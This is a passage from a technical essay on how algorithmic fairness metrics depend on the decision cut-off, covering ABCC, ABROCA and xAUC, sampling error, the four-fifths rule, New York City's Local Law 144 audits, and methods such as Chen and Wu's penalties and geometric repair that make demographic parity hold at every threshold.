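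Even over a sensible range of cut-offs, the average gap can be small when the gap at the cut-off in use is large. Suppose one group's scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and another's all lie between 0.51 and 0.52. A cut-off of 0.51 gives a positive decision to nobody in the first group and everybody in the second, which is the largest possible gap, yet ABCC is only 0.01. The four-person example from Han and colleagues is milder, with a gap of 0.5 and an ABCC of 0.1. Anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every cut-off needs the largest gap rather than the average one. In the earlier two-group example, the largest gap is 0.30, twice the ABCC.

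ABCC also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score and the cut-off in the two-group example leaves every decision unchanged but lowers ABCC from 0.15 to 0.075. Squeezing the original scores into the range from 0.45 to 0.55, while keeping their order, lowers it to 0.015. A developer could therefore make a model look ten times fairer without changing any decision, provided the cut-off moves with the scores.

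Han and colleagues say that a good measure should not change under such a transformation, but they prove this only for ABPC. Stretching part of the scale by some factor lowers both densities there by the same factor, so the area between them stays the same. An auditor can give ABCC the same property by first replacing each score with its percentile rank in the whole population, since rescaling does not affect ranks. That version also suits an organisation that has a fixed number of places to fill and so picks, say, the top 10% rather than everyone above some score.

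ABPC gains its stability by ignoring how far apart the scores are. In the example with scores between 0.50 and 0.52, it takes its maximum value of 2, just as it would if one group scored near 0 and the other near 1. But the groups' positive rates differ only for a narrow range of cut-offs in the first case, and for almost all cut-offs in the second. De Vos and colleagues prefer ABCC, which accounts for distance, because a cut-off is less likely to fall between the places where the two densities differ when those places are close together.

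### Comparing how well scores rank each group

ABCC and ABPC concern demographic parity, which does not depend on who has the outcome. Two other measures do depend on it, and both use each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and scores that rank everyone with the outcome above everyone without it would give 1.

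Josh Gardner and two co-writers introduced ABROCA, the absolute area between two groups' ROC curves, in 2019 to check models that predict how students will do. If $R_a(x)$ is group $a$'s true positive rate when its false positive rate is $x$, then

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 |R_1(x) - R_2(x)|\,dx.$$

ABROCA can detect differences between groups that comparing AUCs would miss, as Borchers and Baker (2024) explain in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. If a model is more accurate for one group in one part of the range and for the other group in another part, the ROC curves cross, and the AUCs may be equal even though the curves differ. In the two-group example the curves do not cross, so ABROCA equals the difference between the AUCs, which are about 0.63 in group 1 and 0.83 in group 2, giving 0.20.

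ABROCA compares groups at equal false positive rates, which the groups generally reach at different thresholds. Researchers often describe it as a comparison across thresholds, which is therefore misleading. In the "matching" case that Hardt and colleagues describe, where one group's scores are the other's plus a constant, ABROCA is zero even though a common threshold gives the groups different error rates. ABROCA shows whether a score separates people equally well within each group, but it doesn't measure where either group's scores fall on the scale.

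*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines the cross-group measure xAUC(1, 2) as the probability that a random person from group 1 who has the outcome scores higher than a random person from group 2 who does not. Swapping the groups gives xAUC(2, 1), and the difference between the two shows whether ranking errors across groups tend to favour one group.

They tested it on COMPAS data for 6,167 defendants, using their own logistic regression in place of Northpointe's scores. The within-group AUCs were close, at 0.737 for black and 0.701 for white defendants. Northpointe had cited this kind of similarity as evidence that its tool was fair. But in comparisons across groups, a white defendant who did not reoffend ranked as safer than a black defendant who committed a new violent offence in 81% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was only 60%.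 The standard errors are about two points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The two-group example shows the opposite pattern. By symmetry, xAUC is about 0.76 in both directions, so it shows no gap between the groups, while ABROCA shows a large difference in how well the scores separate positives from negatives within each group.

A large xAUC difference is harder to interpret, because scores that are correct for everyone can produce one. In the earlier example, one group's risks are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 and the other's from 0.4 to 0.8, and the AUC within each group is 0.64. But when the person with the outcome is from the lower-risk group and the person without it is from the higher-risk group, the scores rank the pair correctly only 22% of the time. With the groups swapped, they do so 92% of the time, a difference of about 70 percentage points even though every score is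 correct. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model was well calibrated in both groups, and they acknowledge that calling the disparity a wrong when base rates differ requires a further assumption about whose risks of being misranked ought to be equal.

### Recent sweeps over the cut-off

An auditor can also plot the gap at many cut-offs instead of relying on a summary measure. *CAFP* (2026) does this for a method that adjusts the output of a trained model. It tests the method on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, using logistic regression, a random forest and boosted decision trees on each. It measures the gap in positive rates at 25 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99 and finds that the method substantially reduces the gap across the range in nearly all settings. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on choosing a particular cut-off, but weaker evidence of parity,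 because the remaining gap may still be large and because almost everybody gets the same decision at cut-offs near 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps the gap small there even without the method.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a similar sweep of thresholds on the same three datasets, but the researchers trained a new model for each threshold. Their training method, SAFER, aims to reduce disparities between combinations of groups, such as race and sex together, and builds the threshold into the training objective. On Adult, SAFER did no worse than an ordinary model at any threshold. On COMPAS it did better between 0.2 and 0.9, and on German Credit it made almost no difference. The sweep shows that the method works for a range of thresholds if the developer knows the threshold in advance. It does not show what would happen if a court or a bank moved the cut-off afterwards, which is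 when parity is fragile.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* ran a face recognition system at several thresholds, but its results need a different caution. The dataset had no demographic labels, so the author, Khalid Alsayed, grouped people by the first letter of their names. At one threshold the system was 90% accurate for names from A to F and 83% accurate for names from S to Z, and the false positive rate was twice as high in the second group. Initials may be loosely related to nationality, but few people would suspect a face recognition system of bias based on them, so gaps of this size can evidently appear between groups that nobody has a reason to compare.

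### Sampling error

ABCC, ABPC and ABROCA add up absolute differences, so every chance difference between samples increases them. This biases them upward when two groups have identical distributions. The sample gap at a single threshold doesn't have this bias, because it is positive in some samples and negative in others, and averages zero. If two samples of 100 people each are drawn from group 2 of the two-group example, the ABCC between them will average about 0.044, nearly a third of the true value for groups 1 and 2. With samples of 10,000, it will average about 0.004.

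Borchers and Baker measured this for ABROCA by simulating a model with a true AUC of 0.8 in both groups. The correct ABROCA was zero each time, but the median was 0.08 with a test set of 100 people, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The problem was worst when one group or one outcome was rare. It was also worse when the groups had similar AUCs, because curves that are close together cross more often by chance. Researchers want ABROCA for groups with similar AUCs because comparing the AUCs alone would miss a real crossing.

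The remedy is to estimate how large the measure would be if group membership made no difference. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, does this by shuffling the group labels many times, recomputing ABROCA after each shuffle, and counting how often the result exceeds the original value. The test is sound but needs a lot of data. With 1,000 people in the test set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. It usually missed differences of 0.05 even with 2,000 people. When one group made up 90% of the sample, 2,000 people were too few to reliably detect even a difference of 0.1. A finding of "no significant bias" from a study of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that there is no bias.

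ABCC is the easier of Han and colleagues' two measures to estimate because it needs only a count of how many people in each group score below each value. ABPC requires estimating the densities, and the analyst has to decide how much to smooth them. Based on the estimates' convergence rates, halving the typical error takes about four times as many people for ABCC and nearly six times as many for ABPC.

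Plotting the entire curve does not avoid the problem, because readers look at the largest gap. With 1,000 people in each of two identical groups, the gap at a cut-off chosen in advance will stay within about 4.4 percentage points in 95% of samples, while the largest gap anywhere on the curve will stay within about 6.1 points. An auditor who checks 25 cut-offs and reports the largest gap has to use the 6.1-point margin.

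These margins also treat the scores as fixed, so they capture only part of the uncertainty. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, estimate the gap between men and women in Adult at a threshold of 0.5 as 17.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.6 to 18.6. The plain network in *Retiring ΔDP* had a gap of 21.8 points on the same prediction task, well outside that interval. The studies used different versions of the dataset and different models, and a confidence interval for one model on one dataset doesn't account for either difference.

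Rudoler and colleagues also show why thresholded gaps are hard to analyse statistically. A small error in a score leaves most people's decisions unchanged but reverses the decision for someone close to the cut-off, so the paper's intervals for the true population gap are valid only if few people are that close.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, examined how much of the variation in group fairness figures comes from training and how much from measurement. They drew 1,000 people at random, trained a model, computed its group fairness, and repeated this 10,000 times. Then they trained one model for each dataset and redrew only the people they tested it on. The fairness figures varied widely in both cases, so a single audit of 1,000 people can mislead even when the model stays the same.

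The choice of training method can also change from one run of an audit to the next. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, built an automated audit that used a rule fixed in advance to choose among five training methods on four census prediction tasks. Rerunning the audit with a new random seed, which also changed the sample of records, changed the recommended method in 53.8% of the comparisons.

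## Hiring tests that check parity at one cut-off

The two best-known legal parity checks in the United States apply to hiring. A federal guideline from 1978 compares groups' pass rates at whatever cut-off the employer uses, and a New York City law on hiring software compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Each checks demographic parity at a single threshold. Both measure the gap as a ratio instead of a difference, and the two measures change differently as the threshold moves.

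### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court read it to cover requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another and have no significant connection to the job, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set a standard for how unequal the results must be in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies look for a group whose selection rate is "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For example, if 60% of men pass a test, at least 48% of women must pass to satisfy the rule.

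Falling short is evidence of what the Guidelines call adverse impact. But a smaller gap can also count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not if it rests on too few people. An employer can keep a test that has adverse impact by validating it, which means showing with data that it measures something the job requires. Validation takes a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the Guidelines, counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance. An employer doesn't need such a study if its procedure has no adverse impact.

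Suppose two groups of applicants take a test. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The table shows the results at four cut scores.

| Higher-scoring group passes | Lower-scoring group passes | Ratio of pass rates | Difference | Ratio of failure rates | Largest gap in averages that meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
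| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 8 points | 2.5 | 0.94 SD |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 17 points | 1.8 | 0.48 SD |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 19 points | 1.4 | 0.25 SD |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 | 6 points | 1.07 | 0.12 SD |

Every row uses the same test and the same applicants. The employer meets the four-fifths rule only if the cut score lets at least about 81% of the higher-scoring group pass. The last column gives the largest gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations (SD), that the rule allows at each pass rate. An employer who passes nearly everyone can use a test with a gap of almost 1 SD, while one who takes only the top tenth breaks the rule with a gap an eighth that size.

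The ratio falls because each small rise in the cut-off removes a larger fraction of the lower-scoring group's remaining passers than of the other group's. A rise of $h$ removes about $h \cdot f_a(t)/P_a(t)$ of group $a$'s passers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this fraction is always larger for the group with the lower average, so the ratio keeps falling as the cut-off rises.

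This lets employers comply by discarding most of the information in the test scores. Suppose a firm can hire a tenth of its applicants. If it hires the top scorers, the ratio will be about 0.37. If it instead sets a pass mark that 95% of the higher-scoring group clear and then draws lots among everyone who passed, it hires just as many people with a ratio of 0.92.

### What personnel psychologists found

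Paul Sackett and Jill Ellingson worked out in 1997 how the ratio depends on both the gap in averages and the selection rate. They also looked at a popular remedy, adding a second test on which the groups do not differ. If the groups differ by a full standard deviation on the first test and the two tests are uncorrelated, the gap on the combined score is about 0.71 standard deviations, not the 0.5 one might expect from averaging the two gaps. With half of the higher-scoring group passing, the ratio is then about 0.48, still far below four-fifths.

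Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer examined the rule by simulation in 2006 and found that it often raises false alarms, flagging tests on which the underlying populations do equally well. False alarms become more common as the pass rate falls. If 100 people from each of two identical groups take a test that half of all applicants pass, chance alone will put one group's pass rate below four-fifths of the other's about one time in nine. This will happen almost 60% of the time if only a tenth pass, and hardly ever if 80% pass. A strict cut score also makes real gaps look larger.

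*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how a ratio of pass rates can depend on very few people. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. Sixteen of 25 white candidates and three of eight black candidates passed, so the black pass rate was 0.59 times the white rate. Two more passes among the eight black candidates would have raised the ratio to 0.98. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

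### Ratios of passing and ratios of failing

James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has argued since the 1980s that most users of such ratios misread them. When an employer lowers a cut score, the relative gap in passing usually shrinks and the relative gap in failing usually grows. In the table, moving from the strictest cut score to the most lenient raises the ratio of pass rates from 0.37 to 0.92, which looks like progress, but it also raises the ratio of failure rates from 1.07 to 2.5, which makes the disparity look worse.

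If the agencies had written their rule for failure rates, objecting whenever one group failed more than 1.25 times as often as another, they would have objected to the most lenient cut score in the table and accepted the strictest.

Scanlan's complaint about policy follows from this. Officials have urged lenders and schools to relax their standards because minority applicants are refused, or minority pupils suspended, at a multiple of the white rate. Relaxing the standards will probably help many of these people, but it will also tend to raise the multiple, so an official who judges institutions by it may penalize those that took the advice. Likewise, when ProPublica raised its cut-off for COMPAS scores, both groups' false positive rates fell and the ratio between them grew.

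A gap of 17 points in pass rates is also a gap of 17 points in failure rates, so the size of the difference is the same whichever rate is compared. Differences can also be converted into numbers of people. At the 80% cut score, 166 more of every 1,000 applicants in the lower-scoring group would pass if their group had the other's pass rate, compared with 63 at the strictest cut score. But differences also depend on the cut-off. In this example, the difference peaks at about 20 points, where 60% of one group and 40% of the other pass, and it approaches zero when almost everyone passes or almost no one does.

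Scanlan prefers to take a pair of rates and calculate the gap in averages that would produce them if both groups had normal distributions with the same spread. This gives the correct gap, half a standard deviation, in every row of the table because the assumption is true there. The groups in the two-group example have the same average risk but different spreads. For them, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.42 standard deviations in favour of group 1 at a threshold of 0.4, no gap at 0.5, and 0.42 in favour of group 2 at 0.6.

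The relative gaps in pass and failure rates can also widen together. In the two-group example, both groups have equal rates at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.6, group 1's pass rate is 0.63 times group 2's, and its failure rate is 1.25 times group 2's. Scanlan's observation that the two gaps move in opposite directions is a good guide when one group scores lower throughout the distribution, but it works poorly when the groups differ mainly in how spread out their scores are.

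### New York's audit at the median

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, ranks or selects candidates for jobs or promotions, if the decision depends largely on its output. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

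The calculation is set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. If a tool selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate, as under the federal guideline. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of a group that scores "above the sample's median score". The impact ratio is then

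$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{scoring rate of the group}}{\text{scoring rate of the highest-scoring group}}.$$

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

In the two-group example, the median of all the scores is 0.5. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1 and the published audit would show no disparity. But an employer who interviews everyone above 0.6 selects 25% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, which gives a ratio of 0.63. At a cut-off of 0.7, the employer selects nobody from group 1 and the ratio is zero.

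An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which are also equal in this example. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticize both versions because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. They give theoretical examples in which the city's measures understate bias, report a similar failure in data from a real recruitment tool, and offer two replacement metrics. The city kept the median even though Holistic AI, the London company where they work, had raised a related problem before the rule was final. Its comment, listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warned that the metric can be misleading when distributions have two peaks. For instance, if half of one group scores 0.1 and half 0.9, while half of the other scores 0.45 and half 0.55, the impact ratio is 1, yet a cut-off of 0.6 excludes the entire second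 group.

The median also depends on who applied. With the same two normal distributions and equally large groups, 60% of one group and 40% of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.67. The ratio falls to 0.63 if the lower-scoring group makes up a tenth of applicants and rises to 0.71 if it makes up nine-tenths. Coarse scores can leave the ratio undefined. If a tool awards one, two or three stars and most applicants get three, the median is three, nobody scores above it, and the ratio is zero divided by zero.

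Employers can share audits too. A firm may rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or if it contributes its own data. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the other employers need not have hired for the same type of job. A shared audit can hardly reflect the cut-off any one of them uses. Even for a single employer, the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process it is part of (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

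The law sets no pass mark for the audit. According to the city's answers to employers, it requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, though other discrimination laws still apply. In the rule's worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants, well below four-fifths, with no comment attached. The same example includes a scoring rate of 75% for a group of four people.

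### Where the two rules stand in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against the four-fifths rule, for reasons mostly unrelated to cut scores. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the EEOC's decision to stop investigating disparate-impact claims. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Act that covers recipients of federal money.

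The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026. It holds that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal results whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It reads Title VII as presuming that aptitude tests are related to the job, and as requiring a plaintiff to identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and causes less disparity. A lower cut score would be an obvious alternative to propose, but the plaintiff would presumably have to prove that the additional people who pass would do the job equally well.

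The opinion also says that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. The table above partly supports this, since with a strict cut score, a gap of an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to violate the four-fifths rule. But in the same table, many tests with real gaps pass the rule comfortably when the cut score is lenient.

The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's summary, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep applying the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw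 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by early December, so the four-fifths rule formally remains in effect, although the agency best placed to enforce it has stopped doing so.

Private lawsuits remain possible because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. But the four-fifths figure is not in the statute, so if the Guidelines are withdrawn, courts will need another way to decide when a gap in pass rates is large enough to matter. Every measure in the table above depends on the cut score, whereas the gap in average scores that Scanlan works back to does not, provided that both groups' scores are normally distributed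 with the same spread.

New York City has been enforcing its law since July 5, 2023, though not very effectively. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. Among 32 companies, city officials had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, which concern handling complaints and checking compliance. Even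 if the department enforces the law better, it will still be checking ratios at the median.

Federal changes could indirectly affect the city's rule, which defines its race and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC each year. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* mentions that the EEOC has proposed to end that reporting. If it does, the city's definition would refer to a report that employers no longer have to file.

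### The case for a fixed audit point

A single fixed cut-off has advantages for a regulator. Anyone with a spreadsheet can compute the share of each group above the median, without knowing who would have done the job well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) defends the city's choice of an impact ratio on this ground, but calls the metric limited and misleading as a test of whether a system is fair. Error rates would require information that employers lack, because they never see how well rejected applicants would have worked.

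Auditing every tool at the median also makes tools easier to compare. A vendor may sell the same software to a bank that interviews half its applicants and a law firm that interviews one in fifty. If the vendor could choose the cut-off at which it reports the ratio, its best choice would be one that nearly everyone passes, where a gap of half a standard deviation between the group averages gives a ratio of 0.92. Fixing the audit at the median prevents this. The median is also a sensible choice because the difference in rates is greatest there when two equally large groups have normal distributions that differ only in their averages.

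It is harder to stop a developer from tuning scores to the audit point. In the half-deviation example, the shares above the median become equal if a tenth of the lower-scoring group moves from just below the median to just above it and a tenth of the other group moves the opposite way. Nobody's score has to change by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The impact ratio at the median rises from 0.67 to 1, but an employer who takes the top tenth of the higher-scoring group still gets a ratio of 0.37. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex, so nobody could lawfully make this swap openly. But a developer who trains a model with a penalty on the gap at the median may get a similar result, even if the model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input.

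The employer's own cut-off would be a natural second point to audit. The city's requirements are only minimums, so an auditor can already report the ratio at that cut-off alongside the ratio at the median. For the employer in the two-group example, the published summary would then give both ratios, 1.00 and 0.63.

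## Making parity hold at every threshold, and what it costs

An auditor who reports the gap at a second cut-off still has to guess which cut-offs employers will use. The guess would not matter if both groups' scores had the same distribution. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued for giving up on parity because the groups' risk distributions differ. Chen and Wu instead proposed making the distributions equal, and other researchers have since found more direct ways to do so. The drawback is that the same score then generally corresponds to a different risk in each group.

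### Training with a penalty on unequal distributions

Chen and Wu call a model threshold-invariant if demographic parity, or equalized odds, holds wherever the cut-off is. They rely on the bound mentioned earlier, $\varepsilon\min(t, 1 - t)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the groups' score densities. For equalized odds they average the gaps in the two error rates and get

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2| + |\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_2|\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1)\min(t, 1 - t),$$

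where $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are the largest density differences among people without the outcome and with it. These bounds are loose. In the two-group example $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, which allows a gap in positive rates of 45 points at a threshold of 0.3 and 75 points at 0.5, where the real gaps are 30 points and zero. But the bounds shrink to zero as the densities converge, so a developer who makes the densities similar enough has a guarantee for every threshold.

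A model normally learns by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the recorded outcomes. Chen and Wu add a second term to the loss: the distance between the two groups' score distributions, multiplied by a weight $\eta$. Training follows the slope of the total, so the distance must change smoothly with the scores. A distance computed from ordinary histograms doesn't, because a small change in a score either leaves the bars unchanged or moves one person from one bar to the next.

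Their histogram penalty solves this by spreading each person over several neighbouring bars with bell-shaped weights. If $h_{1j}$ and $h_{2j}$ are the heights of bar $j$ in the two groups' smoothed histograms, the distance is

$$d = \sum_j (h_{1j} - h_{2j}) \log \frac{h_{1j}}{h_{2j}}.$$

No term can be negative, and the sum is zero only when all the bars match.

The Gaussian penalty uses raw scores, the numbers a model computes before it squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. It treats each group's raw scores as normally distributed, so that only the means $\mu_a$ and variances $\sigma_a^2$ need to match:

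$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + \sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2} - 2\right).$$

In the two-group example, a logistic model's raw scores would average zero in both groups, but their variances would be about 0.23 and 3.29. The Gaussian penalty is about 6.2, all of it due to the difference in variances, so a penalty on average scores alone would have been zero. However, the Gaussian penalty is also zero when two groups' scores have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions.

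For equalized odds, Chen and Wu apply either penalty separately to people with the outcome and people without it. They prefer the Gaussian version because it is quicker to compute and did about as well in their tests. Both versions require the developer to know people's groups during training but not afterwards.

### The COMPAS experiment

The test used the Broward County data on black and white defendants. Chen and Wu predicted reoffending from age, gender, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. For each criterion, they trained a logistic regression and two support vector machines (classifiers that find the boundary with the widest margin between the two outcomes), each with both penalties, for a total of six models. For comparison, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and models using earlier parity constraints by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues. They then moved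 the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 and recorded how much the gap varied.

| Criterion and model | Accuracy | Gap at the default threshold | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds: no constraint | 68.4% | 0.188 | 0.037 |
| Equalized odds: earlier constraint | 63.2% | 0.120 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds: Chen and Wu's six models | 62.7–63.3% | 0.096–0.137 | 0.009–0.029 |
| Demographic parity: no constraint | 68.4% | 0.225 | 0.044 |
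| Demographic parity: earlier constraint | 57.4% | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Demographic parity: Chen and Wu's six models | 56.2–58.4% | 0.035–0.075 | 0.014–0.024 |

The earlier equalized-odds constraint reduced the gap at the default threshold but made it vary more across thresholds than it did with no constraint. This is direct evidence that constraining a model at one cut-off can make it more sensitive to the choice of cut-off. The gap varied much less in Chen and Wu's models. But the standard deviation measures only how much the gap varies, not how large it is, so a model with a 20-point gap at every threshold would have a standard deviation of zero. At the default threshold, their models still had gaps of 10 to 14 points, about as large as the earlier method's.

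For demographic parity, the improvement over the earlier constraint was slight. The standard deviation was the same or a little lower, but the range between the largest and smallest gaps was wider in four of the six models. Chen and Wu used one random split of the data, with fewer than 2,000 people in the test set, so chance could easily explain differences of this size.

The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. By Chouldechova's counts, about 54% of these defendants did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 54% of the time. The ordinary model beats that baseline by 14 percentage points, and the models with demographic parity beat it by about three.

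### Matching people by rank

Without the smoothing, Chen and Wu's distance becomes infinite when one group has people in a histogram bar and the other has none, as happens below 0.3 in the two-group example. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move to make two distributions match, stays finite even when they don't overlap. *AdapFair* uses it for that reason, and *RECAST* (2026) redefines Chen and Wu's measures of threshold-invariant fairness in terms of it.

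Jiang and colleagues give another reason to use it. If an adjustment moves someone's score from $s$ to $T(s)$, the decision about that person changes only if the threshold lies between the two scores. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of a change is $|s - T(s)|$, so the average distance scores move is also the expected share of decisions that change. The smallest possible average is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.15 in the two-group example, so giving group 1 the same distribution as group 2 would change 15% of group 1's decisions, on average, at a randomly chosen threshold.

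The method moves every group to a common target distribution, chosen to change as few decisions as possible across the whole population. When one of two groups is larger, that target is the larger group's distribution, because then only the smaller group's scores change. If a bank has nine times as many customers in one group as in the other, the least disruptive adjustment awkwardly leaves the majority's scores alone and changes only the minority's.

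Jiang and colleagues reach the target in two ways. One penalizes a logistic regression for how far each group's scores are from the target. The other leaves the trained model alone and matches percentiles, so that someone at the 80th percentile of their group gets the score at the 80th percentile of the target. Percentile matching is fast but, unlike one version of the penalized regression, requires knowing each person's group when the score is used.

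Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, one of which records whether 41,188 bank customers in five age groups took out a term deposit. The ordinary model's positive rates differed by an average of about 6 percentage points per pair of groups across all thresholds. They then used the method of Hardt and colleagues to compute a separate threshold for each group, and shifted each group's scores by a constant so that all groups shared a cut-off of 0.5. Their measure of total disparity at 0.5 fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average gap over all thresholds rose to about 11 points per pair. A constant shift puts the right share of each group above 0.5 but can widen the gaps at every other cut-off. Percentile matching reduced the average gap to 0.6 points and raised the error rate only from 9.4% to 10.0%.

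The penalized regressions had the smallest gaps overall, in part because they no longer separated people at the usual cut-off. In predicting whether a community was among the 30% with the most crime, the penalized model had no gap at 0.5, but its error rate was 31.3%, compared with 11.6% for the ordinary model. Labelling every community low-crime would give an error rate of about 30%. On German Credit, where 30% of applicants are bad risks, the penalized model also had no gap at 0.5, and its error rate was 30.6%.

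### Repairing the two-group example

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, use a compromise target that does not leave all the adjusting to the smaller group. Their method, geometric repair, starts from a person's percentile in their own group. It looks up the score at that percentile in each group and averages the two, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. For someone in group 1 with score $s$, the fully repaired score is

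$$T_1(s) = \rho_1 s + \rho_2 F_2^{-1}(F_1(s)),$$

where $F_1(s)$ is the person's percentile and $F_2^{-1}$ gives the group 2 score at that percentile. A developer who wants less than full repair can move everyone only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the old score to the new one. The average gap in positive rates falls in proportion, so $\lambda = 0.5$ halves it.

In the two-group example, the top of group 1 is at 0.7 and the top of group 2 at 1, so both go to 0.85. The bottoms, at 0.3 and 0, both go to 0.15. Working out the percentiles in between gives

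$$T_1(s) = 1.75s - 0.375, \qquad T_2(s) = 0.7s + 0.15.$$

Both groups' repaired scores are now spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.85, so demographic parity holds at every threshold. A cut-off of 0.75 selects the top 14% of each group, which is everyone with a true risk above 0.64 in group 1 and above 0.86 in group 2. A member of group 1 with a risk of 0.65 therefore gets a positive decision, while a member of group 2 with a risk of 0.85 does not. Using one cut-off on repaired scores has the same effect as using separate cut-offs on risk, so Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to holding equally risky people to different thresholds applies here too.

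The selection is also less accurate. With 1,000 people in each group, the cut-off selects about 286 people, of whom 229 have the outcome. The 286 people with the highest risks all belong to group 2, and 245 of them have the outcome. After the repair, 67% of the people selected from group 1 have the outcome, compared with 93% of those selected from group 2.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also want to equalize error rates, for which full repair may go too far. They search for the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest average gap in the chosen rate, estimated at 100 random thresholds. The search is easy because the average gap is a convex function of $\lambda$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The function is convex because each percentile of each group's scores changes linearly with $\lambda$. The distance between two such percentiles is therefore convex in $\lambda$, and so is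 the sum of these distances.

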